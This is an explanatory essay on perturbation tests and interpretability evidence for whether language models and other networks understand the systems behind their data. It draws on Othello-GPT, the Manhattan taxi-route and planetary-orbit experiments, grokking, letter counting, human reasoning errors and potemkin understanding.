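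Invariance matters more for predicting what happens outside that range. Success on both open questions and multiple choice is stronger evidence that a model will cope with a third format if the same heads handle both than if different heads do. So far, the evidence for this comes mainly from image networks. The formats that Opiełka and colleagues used are all common in ordinary text, so format-specific mechanisms had probably been trained on many examples. A more direct test would be to disable a language model's concept heads and see whether its accuracy falls further in an unusual format than in a familiar one.

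## Whether a model has learned the system behind its data

Researchers can't fully check how a language model represents truth or antonyms, because nobody has a complete description of how it ought to represent them. They can make this kind of check in a small artificial domain such as a board game, where the rules are few and exact and a short program can work out the position after any list of moves. If a network trains only on such lists, researchers can compare its internal activity with the true position and ask whether it has recovered the system that produced the data or only predicts the data well.

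### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, which depend on the whole game so far.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in a game of Othello from a list of the earlier moves, each named by its square. They never gave it the rules or showed it the board. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

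To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%. Some positions from the missing games still appeared in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but the network had not been trained on those games' move sequences.

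The researchers then trained probes to identify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that was a small neural network was wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, so the network seemed to store the board in a complicated form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler form, in which the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view. Black is the current player on one turn and the opponent on the next, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its weights every turn. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

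To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues altered its internal activity until the probe reported a different state for one square, leaving the list of moves unchanged. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The method also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a fixed list of numbers for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the network's internal activity.

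These alterations change the inside of the network instead of its input, and they should change its answer. They are stronger evidence than the probes, because a network that had only learned which moves tend to follow which would be unlikely to predict the right moves for an impossible board. Freeborn concludes that Othello-GPT meets his definition of understanding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

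### Many local rules

A person needs only one rule for flipping discs, which works in any direction from any square. Othello-GPT seems to work out the board differently. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work in which Lin and colleagues found that many of the network's neurons follow narrow rules. One neuron becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the network's representation of the board towards one where B4, C4 and D4 all belong to that player.

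This rule covers only those squares, so other neurons must handle the same pattern elsewhere. The rule can also be wrong, because a move to A4 does not always trap the discs beside it. Later layers must then correct the mistake. Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal, and interventions showed that the network's predictions depend on these neurons.

The network may not need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the board became fully correct. Late in a game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues might be enough. But altering the represented board still changed the predictions in late positions, which suggests that the network uses both the board and simpler cues.

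Local rules are not necessarily a sign of poor learning. A person following a game updates the board after every move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to do this. Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that it also contains a more general procedure that nobody has found.

### Same situation, different history

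A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a model tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board. Two different positions may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column fills up.

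The researchers therefore compare longer continuations. Let C(s) be the set of continuations that a model accepts after a history s, where accepting one means giving every step in it a probability above 1%. They use two measures:

- **Compression.** If two histories s₁ and s₂ lead to the same situation, C(s₁) and C(s₂) should be the same.
- **Distinction.** If they lead to different situations, C(s₁) and C(s₂) should differ as the true rules require. Recall is the share of the true differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are true.

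Compression tests invariance under perturbations that replace one history with another that has the same result. Distinction tests selectivity. A model that accepts every continuation scores perfectly on compression but has zero recall on distinction.

### The taxi experiment

Vafa and colleagues tried these measures on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and trained transformers to continue lists of directions such as "north" and "east". One model learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random walks. All three produced valid routes for at least 96% of journeys that were not in the training data. The model trained on shortest routes did so with routes that were the shortest possible 97% of the time.

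The researchers then imposed detours by replacing some of each model's turns with random legal ones. They always left a way to reach the destination.

| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (precision) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
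| Distinction (recall) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes with 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

A driver with a map can recover from a wrong turn, but two of the models almost never recovered from several. Their training routes contained few or no wrong turns, so they had little opportunity to learn how to recover. Detours were more like the training data of the model trained on random routes, because those routes often wandered. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that it had learned the map than the same success would be for the other two.

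The scores for compression and distinction are harder to interpret. A model trained on shortest routes can be expected to give a legal but roundabout turn a probability below 1%, so its low recall may partly reflect what it was trained to do. The detour test avoids this problem because any legal route to the destination counts as correct.

Compression is also a strict measure. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories, and the pair failed if the model accepted any continuation after one history but not the other. Suppose the 30 continuations contain 1,000 turns in total. If its mistakes were independent, a model that treated 99.93% of turns consistently would still fail about half the pairs. The score of 0.50 for the model trained on random routes could therefore come from rare inconsistencies.

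The researchers also drew the street map implied by 6,400 of this model's routes, using real streets wherever possible and adding a false one only when a route contained an impossible turn. The resulting map has streets that pass over other streets, and some that run in a different direction from their label. About 20% of the routes were invalid, but random errors would not explain the map, because when the researchers inserted them into correct routes at the same rate, the result looked much more like Manhattan. The map shows which streets would have to exist for the routes to work, but the network need not contain any such map.

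The same measures gave very different results for two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored at least 0.98 on all of them, while the one trained on tournament games scored 0.00 on compression. When the researchers replaced 10% of the second model's moves with random legal ones, the share of games it completed legally fell from 100% to 5%. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games provide less evidence of the rules than random games do. This fits the earlier argument that a learner can acquire only the invariances evident in its data.

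Larger language models had similar problems. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues fixed the arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression because it often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected it after an equivalent set. These results are too old to show what current models can do.

### Planets without Newton

The detour test keeps the task the same and changes the conditions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, changed the task instead. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Kepler could also predict orbits, so the researchers wanted to know whether the model had gone further and learned something like Newton's law of gravity,

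F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where F is the force between the sun and a planet, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

After extra training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. It was then trained on forces from 10,000 solar systems, and a program searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. On five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the program was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

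This comparison is not entirely fair, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which the transformer could hardly work out from positions alone. A heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to move, so its mass barely affects its path. The sun's slight wobble could reveal the mass, but the researchers rounded positions to about 1.4% of the distance between the Earth and the sun, and Jupiter shifts the sun by only about 0.5% of that distance.

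The missing masses could explain why the formulas were wrong, but not why the predictions for our own solar system were poor. Each planet's mass is constant, so the force on it should point towards the sun and weaken with the square of the distance. A model that had learned this would need only a few examples to find the right scale for each planet.

The orbit experiment uses a general method that the researchers call an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes described earlier, it retrains the model on many small new tasks and examines how the model generalises from them. For Othello, they assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random, trained a model on a few examples, and checked whether it made the same prediction for two lists of moves leading to the same board. A transformer previously trained on Othello scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, but one with no previous Othello training scored 0.71.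 The trained model scored 0.62 on giving different boards different predictions, while the untrained one scored 0.84.

Vafa and colleagues found that their Othello models tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When they trained a model to output the board, the board it produced often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right legal moves. The original task required only legal moves, so the models had apparently kept the information that task needed.

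These findings are compatible with the interventions on Othello-GPT. A network can use a representation of the board to choose moves, even if retraining it on a few examples strengthens some other feature that happens to fit them. Similarly, the original readouts of the Waterbirds networks relied on the background, although the networks also represented the birds. The inductive bias probe therefore measures what a model reuses when it is retrained, which may be less than what it represents.

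### The fractured understanding hypothesis

Freeborn argues that mixed results like these are typical. His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis holds that neural networks often understand something real about a system, but in fragments instead of through a few general principles. The fragmentation can take five forms:

- The network's internal variables do not match the natural variables of the system. Othello-GPT's use of "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white" is a mild case.
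- The network uses a patchwork of local rules where a few principles would cover everything.
- A small change to the input moves it from the territory of one local rule to that of another, so the answer changes abruptly.
- The network relies on a regularity that holds only in its training data, as the grass detector does.
- The network mixes several properties together in the same units, which makes them hard to separate or reuse.

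He gives three reasons why patchworks are common. A large network can represent a huge number of them. Training improves a network in small steps, so the network may learn local rules before general ones. Once those rules predict the training data well, there is little pressure to replace them.

In one of his examples, a network overcomes this tendency. He trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113, so 110 + 5 gives 2. The training data contained 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got almost all of these right but did badly on the other pairs for a long time. Then its accuracy on them rose sharply to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

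The network's scores for each possible answer had a simple wave-like structure, which fits an earlier analysis in which Neel Nanda and others found that a similar network turned each number into a rotation. For example, the number a could stand for a rotation of a/113 of a full turn. Rotating by 110/113 and then by 5/113 makes one full turn plus 2/113, which ends in the same direction as rotating by 2/113 alone. The same procedure works for every pair, including those the network has never seen.

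The change depended on how the network was trained. Freeborn used weight decay, which penalises large parameters and so favours simpler solutions. He reports that without it, such a network keeps memorising indefinitely. Beckmann and Queloz add that the network's internal complexity usually drops during grokking, as if it had replaced a long list of examples with a shorter rule.

Freeborn's Mars example shows how much can depend on the assumptions people build into a system. He used some of Tycho Brahe's observations to train two systems to predict the planet's position in the sky from the date. The simpler system fitted one curve to each of the two coordinates. It captured real patterns, such as the times when Mars appears to move backwards, but it did not model the planet's orbit.

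The other system assumed that Mars moves around the sun on an ellipse and adjusted the ellipse to fit the observations. It estimated the Martian year at 687.05 days, close to the modern figure of 687. Its estimate of eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle, was 0.096, compared with a modern value of 0.093. But Freeborn had supplied the idea of an ellipse, and he accepts that it's debatable how much of the understanding belongs to the network. Vafa and colleagues cite a similar result, in which a network recovered Newton's law of gravitation after researchers had built his laws of motion into its design.

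The hypothesis would be hard to refute as it stands. Freeborn says that fragmentation is common but not inevitable, so almost any mixture of successes and failures fits the hypothesis. It would be easier to test if researchers could identify a network's local rules and use them to predict which inputs the network will get wrong. Othello-GPT shows that a fragmented mechanism need not produce fragmented behaviour. The evidence for narrow rules comes from networks trained on random games, and a network trained that way scored almost perfectly on both compression and distinction.

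### Similar outputs from different mechanisms

Freeborn relates his view to the Fractured Entangled Representation hypothesis of Kumar and colleagues (2025). They argue that training a network towards a fixed objective can split one ability into disconnected, redundant fragments, which then become entangled with the fragments of other abilities. This can happen even when the network's outputs are excellent.

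Suppose two programs produce identical drawings of a car. In one, a single number sets the size of both wheels. In the other, each wheel has its own number, and the number for the front wheel also affects the colour of the door. Nobody could tell the programs apart from the drawings alone. But making the wheels bigger takes one change in the first program, while in the second it takes two and also changes the colour of the door.

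The two hypotheses overlap most in the last of Freeborn's five forms, where a network mixes several properties together. But Freeborn mainly examines how well a network's internal model matches the system it represents, while Kumar and colleagues examine how the network organises its abilities. A network could represent every relevant property of a system accurately but organise them in a way that makes them hard to change separately.

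A perturbation test that examines only answers can miss this kind of fragmentation, because separate fragments may all give the right answer on every input tested. Retraining the network on a new task is more likely to reveal it, since a fragmented ability may have to be corrected in several places. Fragmentation could explain the poor transfer that Vafa and colleagues found, but so could a failure to represent the relevant properties at all. Finding the cause would require examining the network's internal representations.

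## What failing or passing a perturbation test proves

A student does well on every arithmetic test her tutor sets, but no better than chance on tests from other instructors. The tutor starts to wonder whether she cheated, or memorised the answers to questions he had used before. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use this example to introduce the robustness strategy, an argument that critics use against crediting language models with mental capacities. It has three steps:

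1. If a model has a capacity C, it should do well on any type of task for which C is enough.
2. The model fails one such task.
3. C is therefore no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, so we should be less confident that the model has it.

The conclusion is a matter of degree. How far confidence should fall depends on how much more likely the failure is without the capacity than with it:

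odds of C after the failure = odds of C before × P(failure | C) / P(failure | no C).

Suppose a tester is 80% confident that a model can do arithmetic, or odds of 4 to 1. If 5% of capable models and 50% of the others would fail the perturbation test, a failure lowers the odds to 0.4 to 1, or 29% confidence. If the test has a confusing format, so that 40% of capable models and 70% of the others would fail it, a failure lowers the tester's confidence only to 70%.

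Step 1 also applies to fewer tasks than it seems, because hardly any task needs only one capacity. A written arithmetic test requires reading as well as arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that failures can be informative but raise four objections to how critics use them: a failure may have another explanation, people make similar errors, the boundaries of contamination are unclear, and it is hard to say how broadly to define a capacity.

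### Competence and performance

Other explanations are possible because competence, what a system is internally able to do, differs from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction for language in 1965. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim".

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives an example from research on infants. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. But they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. Poor control of their hands could explain the dropped toys.

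The distinction can also confirm that a capacity is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, so the vocal tract was not the only obstacle.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines machine competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and describes three things that can make a competent language model fail.

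A model may fail a test because the task demands something beyond the ability being tested. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a tester can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or can compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that comparing the probabilities often gave better results, so answering questions about grammar was an extra demand. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of what a character in a story believes. A model that can't answer in the required format may still give the right completion a higher probability.

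A model may also have too little computation available. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It was given a sentence about glow sticks in mason jars and had to fill in what was too big, forcing the writer to get larger jars. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

The third cause is interference from another mechanism. Networks that learn to add numbers modulo 113, like the one Freeborn trained, can already have a general procedure while memorised answers still cause errors.

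Such an explanation can be tested if it identifies a specific obstacle, because removing that obstacle should make the failure disappear. This happened with the infants but not with Nim. The change must also not give the answer away, as the hint that raised GPT-4's accuracy on stories about transparent containers did. Without such a test, a critic can fairly object that the explanation could excuse any failure, because "ideal conditions" can always be made a little more ideal.

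### Counting letters

Until recently, language models often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation that a model receives tokens instead of letters, so "strawberry" might arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare the mistake to a limit of perception rather than thought, so they think it reveals little about a model's cognitive capacities.

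Tokens do not make counting impossible, however. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the number in each of its tokens, here 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A model could in principle store the count for every token in its vocabulary and add up the counts for the tokens in a word.

The number of tokens in a word also does little to predict whether models count its letters correctly. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models on words of 4 to 10 characters. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time. Accuracy correlated at −0.31 with the true count and −0.21 with word length, but only −0.05 with the number of tokens. Tokens mattered more when models had to give a letter's position, where accuracy fell as the token containing that letter got longer. These correlations compare one tokenised word with another,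 so they can't show how well the same models would count if they received single letters.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied small models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. The models had to give the count immediately, and the right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Most scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. But linear probes on the word's last token recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, for words the probes had not been trained on. The probes could recover the count even when the model's answer was wrong.

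The researchers then traced how the answer formed. In the last layers, a few components lowered the probability of the right count and raised that of a stock answer, such as the "1" that one Qwen model nearly always gave. Datta and colleagues conclude that these models represent the count but fail to use it. Probes also did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, so some of the information was lost earlier.

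Whether these models are competent at counting depends on whether they count correctly once the obstacle is removed. Uzan and Pinter note that telling a model to spell the word first helps to some extent. If the model then counts correctly, it was already competent by Millière and Rathkopf's definition. If it still answers "1", it has the information but can't use it, and its failure on "strawberry" was a fair sign of that.

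### Errors that people make too

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say "two". *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* notes that this often happens even when they know the Ark was Noah's. People are more likely to miss the error when the wrong word is similar to the right one. In an example from *Do language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), many people don't notice when a question calls Snoopy, the cartoon dog, a cat, but they are more likely to notice if it calls him a mouse.

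Early language models answered "two" to the Moses question, as people often do. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that models get the surgeon riddle wrong in much the same way, because a familiar question prompts its usual answer too quickly. Nobody concludes from people's mistakes on the Moses question that they can't understand questions.

The subject matter of an argument also affects human reasoning. Given that all students read and that some people who read also write essays, people often accept the conclusion that some students write essays. When the second premise is instead that some people who read are professors, far fewer accept that some students are professors. Both arguments have the same invalid form, since the readers in the second premise need not include any students. In an earlier experiment, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was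 believable.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared people and models on newly written problems of this kind. Both tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. The researchers also gave both the Wason selection task. In the abstract version, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, a person must turn over the D and the 7, but many choose the 3 instead of the 7. In earlier research, even mathematicians solved this version less than half the time. The task is much easier when the cards stand for people in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. In the new experiment, people overall did not do significantly better than chance, but both people and models usually did better with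 realistic rules.

People do better on the Wason selection task when the cards show drinks and ages instead of letters and numbers. The change doesn't affect the logic, so this is a perturbation test that people fail. A critic who thinks such a failure proves that a model can't reason should conclude the same about people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the habit of judging machines against an inflated picture of human competence "anthropofabulation."

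The critic could reply that people can often correct themselves. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, those who spent longer on the Wason task did better. A model that repeats its mistake however long it reasons would be in a worse position than they are. The critic could also accept the conclusion about people. Perhaps most of us have no general ability to reason from a rule regardless of its subject, only habits that work well on familiar subjects. In that case, human errors give us no reason to think that models have the general ability.

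Human errors don't excuse every failure by a model. On HANS, BERT failed mainly where the word-overlap rule gave the wrong answer, but people did about equally well whether the rule was right or wrong. When Gardner and colleagues answered each other's contrast sets, their scores fell less than the models' did. So researchers have to compare models with people separately for each kind of change.

### How new a question must be, and how narrow a capacity

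When a model passes a familiar test but fails a new version, critics often attribute the difference to contamination. Grzankowski and colleagues object that nobody has said how different a question must be to count as new. Changing the characters' names in a story about beliefs is a minor variation, and a model that saw the original in training has arguably seen the new version too. A story with a different plot is more clearly new. But the more a tester changes, the more likely the new question is to be harder, so a failure may reflect only the added difficulty.

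Testers can answer this objection without knowing exactly where contamination ends. They can use questions that differ from the training data by several known amounts, as in Golsefid's tests, which use five levels of each change. If accuracy falls steadily as the questions become less familiar but no harder for people, memorization is a good explanation.

The more philosophical objection is that the same behaviour can show a capacity under one definition and not under another. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. A very detailed definition of belief might require this discomfort, so a system that never felt it would have no beliefs. But even a chess computer has beliefs if the definition is undemanding enough.

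The problem also affects ordinary abilities. Without worked examples, GPT-4 was far better at adding in base ten than in base nine. It could therefore add in base ten, but lacked a reliable ability to add in arbitrary bases. A defender could keep claiming that the model is competent by narrowing the ability after each failure, until it covers only the sums the model gets right, and a critic could broaden the ability until the model fails.

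The remedy is to define the capacity before the test by listing the tasks it should cover. How broad the list should be depends on how people will use the system. Base nine is irrelevant to an accountant who needs sums in base ten, but it matters to a researcher asking whether the model has learned the general procedure.

### The argument from success

A pass supports an argument that runs the other way:

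1. A system without the capacity would probably fail somewhere in the perturbation family.
2. The system passes throughout.
3. We should therefore be more confident that it has the capacity.

Suppose a tester thinks a system has a 50% chance of being capable, and 95% of capable systems would pass the test. If only 5% of incapable systems would pass, a pass raises the tester's confidence that the system is capable to 95%. If a shortcut lets 90% of incapable systems pass, a pass raises that confidence only to 51%.

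Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a reason to accept the first premise when the range of changes is wide. A heuristic works only where some convenient fact holds. For example, BERT's word-overlap rule worked on ordinary test sentences but failed on HANS. A rule this narrow can't explain a model's continued success where that fact doesn't hold.

Yetman's main example is Maha, who is driving home when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, a trip she has never made from there. If she arrives home with them, she may have used a map, or she may have tried every street, or taken every right turn out of habit and happened to reach the school. Blocking one of the turns, or starting her in another city, would probably expose the right-turn habit but not stop someone with a good map.

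Patel and Pavlick tested a language model with a change of this kind. They gave it 60 pairs of colour codes and names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. They then changed which name went with which code but kept the relations between the colours the same. Pairs memorised in training no longer helped, but the model still scored 36%. When they shuffled the pairs at random, which removed the structure, it scored 13%. Yetman takes this as evidence that the model used the structure of the colour space. It was far from mastering the task, though, since the right name was missing from its top three answers nearly two-thirds of the time.

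Yetman adds two qualifications. First, no behaviour can prove that a system has an internal representation, because some other process could always have produced the same behaviour. Second, whether a system counts as robust depends on which conditions matter. Maha's habit is reliable in one city with no roadworks, and BERT's rule is reliable on many ordinary datasets, so anyone who calls a heuristic narrow has to say which conditions it ought to cover.

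### Lookup tables and rule books

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a conversation without being intelligent. It looks up each reply in a table that has a suitable response to anything a person might say. If the table covers every rewording, the machine would pass any perturbation test given in conversation.

Block's machine shows that success does not logically guarantee understanding. It does less to weaken the argument above, which is about probability, because nobody could build it. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ messages of 20 words. Even if only one in a billion made sense, the machine's table would need 10⁵¹ entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

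A network could pass a test of two-digit addition by memorising every answer, because there are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so success on a random sample of those is much better evidence of a general method. Millière and Rathkopf say that a giant table of memorised sums would not be competence at addition, because it could not be applied to new cases, but that a general method would count even if it differed from the one people use.

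The rule book in Searle's Chinese Room could be just a list of messages and replies, or it could contain general procedures for working out a reply. If it is just a list, the room is another version of Block's machine. A room that uses general procedures would be competent by Millière and Rathkopf's definition, and passing a perturbation test would be correct evidence of that. Searle would still deny that the room understands Chinese, because the person inside only handles symbols. Changing the messages can't settle whether he is right, since he and his opponents both expect the room to pass. Perturbation tests provide evidence about competence, but not about whether competence is enough for understanding.

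A more practical problem arises when a model has trained on the changes that the test uses. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025, leading models correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" when asked directly, but slight variations, such as adding an r to the word, could still make them fail. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on this question. Its examples of failure came from a few attempts to make the models fail, so they don't show how often such variations caused errors.

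An ability can be real even if the model was trained on the perturbation used to test it. Developers often train networks this way to ignore certain changes, and a pupil who has practised past exam papers may understand the subject well. But passing the test then gives little evidence about other changes, because a model that had learned only the practised variations would pass as well as one with a general method. A better test leaves some kinds of change out of training, as McCoy and colleagues did when they held back some of the HANS templates from BERT.

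### Potemkin understanding

Examiners trust short tests even though a pupil could in principle misunderstand the subject in countless ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why such tests work for people and why they may not work for models.

A haiku is a poem whose three lines have five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will define haiku incorrectly and write them incorrectly for the same reason. In practice people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to rule out all of those misunderstandings.

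In the paper's notation, an interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone S is a smallest set of questions for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the concept. This guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h, the set of human interpretations. A model that can misunderstand in ways people never do may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. This is called potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the legend.

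The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone, then asked the model to use the concept.

| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
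| Generate | Construct a game in which a given player has a dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku with a missing section | 0.40 | 40% |

The rates cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly. The classification rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so guessing between two options would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own line didn't rhyme.

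The researchers also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later to judge which it was. A score of 0 meant that a model's judgments always matched its earlier answers, and 1 meant that they matched no more often than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 0.03. Contradictions of this kind suggest that a model has no single consistent interpretation of the concept, right or wrong.

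### Criticisms of the Potemkin study

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, defining a concept correctly doesn't prove understanding even in people. The post also criticises the study for having no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but examples can't show how often people would fail the same tasks. The post's corrected figures understate the problem because it halves all three rates, although Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the one for classification.

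Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. In a further analysis, they counted a keystone as passed only if the model had also classified several examples correctly. Performance on further questions improved only modestly, so treating a definition as sufficient doesn't entirely explain the gap.

The potemkin framework also barely distinguishes competence from performance. It treats a model's answers as a fixed interpretation, so a single wrong answer after a correct keystone counts as potemkin understanding. By that standard, a poet who miscounted one line would not understand haiku. Occasional slips probably don't explain error rates of 28% to 40%, but some of the errors could come from a weakness that has little to do with the concept. For example, a model that is bad at counting syllables will write bad haiku even if it understands what a haiku is.

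The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. A later result suggests that a gap between knowing a definition and using it can also have a more ordinary cause. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models notice when part of a definition is missing. For instance, standby redundancy means keeping spare parts inactive until a primary part fails, but the altered definition didn't say which part had to fail. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both set to reason before answering, accepted the altered definition. In 78 cases, both accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected.

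In another case, Claude rated an incomplete definition as correct, but its written reasoning included the missing words. The model had evidently learned the full definition and filled the gap without flagging it, much as people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know it was Noah. Its failure to catch the omission is poor evidence that it didn't understand the term.

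### What makes a result more informative

A test result is most informative when systems with the capacity being tested would probably produce different results from systems without it. Choosing the perturbations in advance helps because a tester who keeps searching for failures will nearly always find one. If a competent model makes a random slip on 2% of questions, a tester who tries 100 perturbations has an 87% chance of finding at least one failure. The model would look incompetent if the tester reported only the failures instead of all 100 results.

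A perturbation can make a task harder, so difficulty needs a separate check. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat people on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?". Lewis and Mitchell then used a scrambled alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that this version requires counting positions in the scrambled alphabet, which models did badly without tools. A separate test of counting in that alphabet would help show whether the models failed at the analogy or at the counting.

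A human baseline is useful only if people and models take the test under comparable conditions. In one study of deeply nested sentences, people did better than language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: giving machines human limits, giving people the machines' limits, and choosing suitable materials for each. An example of the second involves image networks that label patterns of noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People would never describe the noise that way, but the networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from a list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance. Other differences are harder to explain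 this way. Nine image networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial, although the networks easily learned other relations, such as whether one shape was inside another.

Millière and Rathkopf consider looking inside the model the most direct way to find out whether a failure had a cause other than a lack of competence. For the letter-counting models, however, a probe can show that the right count is present, but not that only the late layers prevent the right answer. A stronger test would disable the components that suppress the count and check whether the model then answers correctly, including on words of different lengths.
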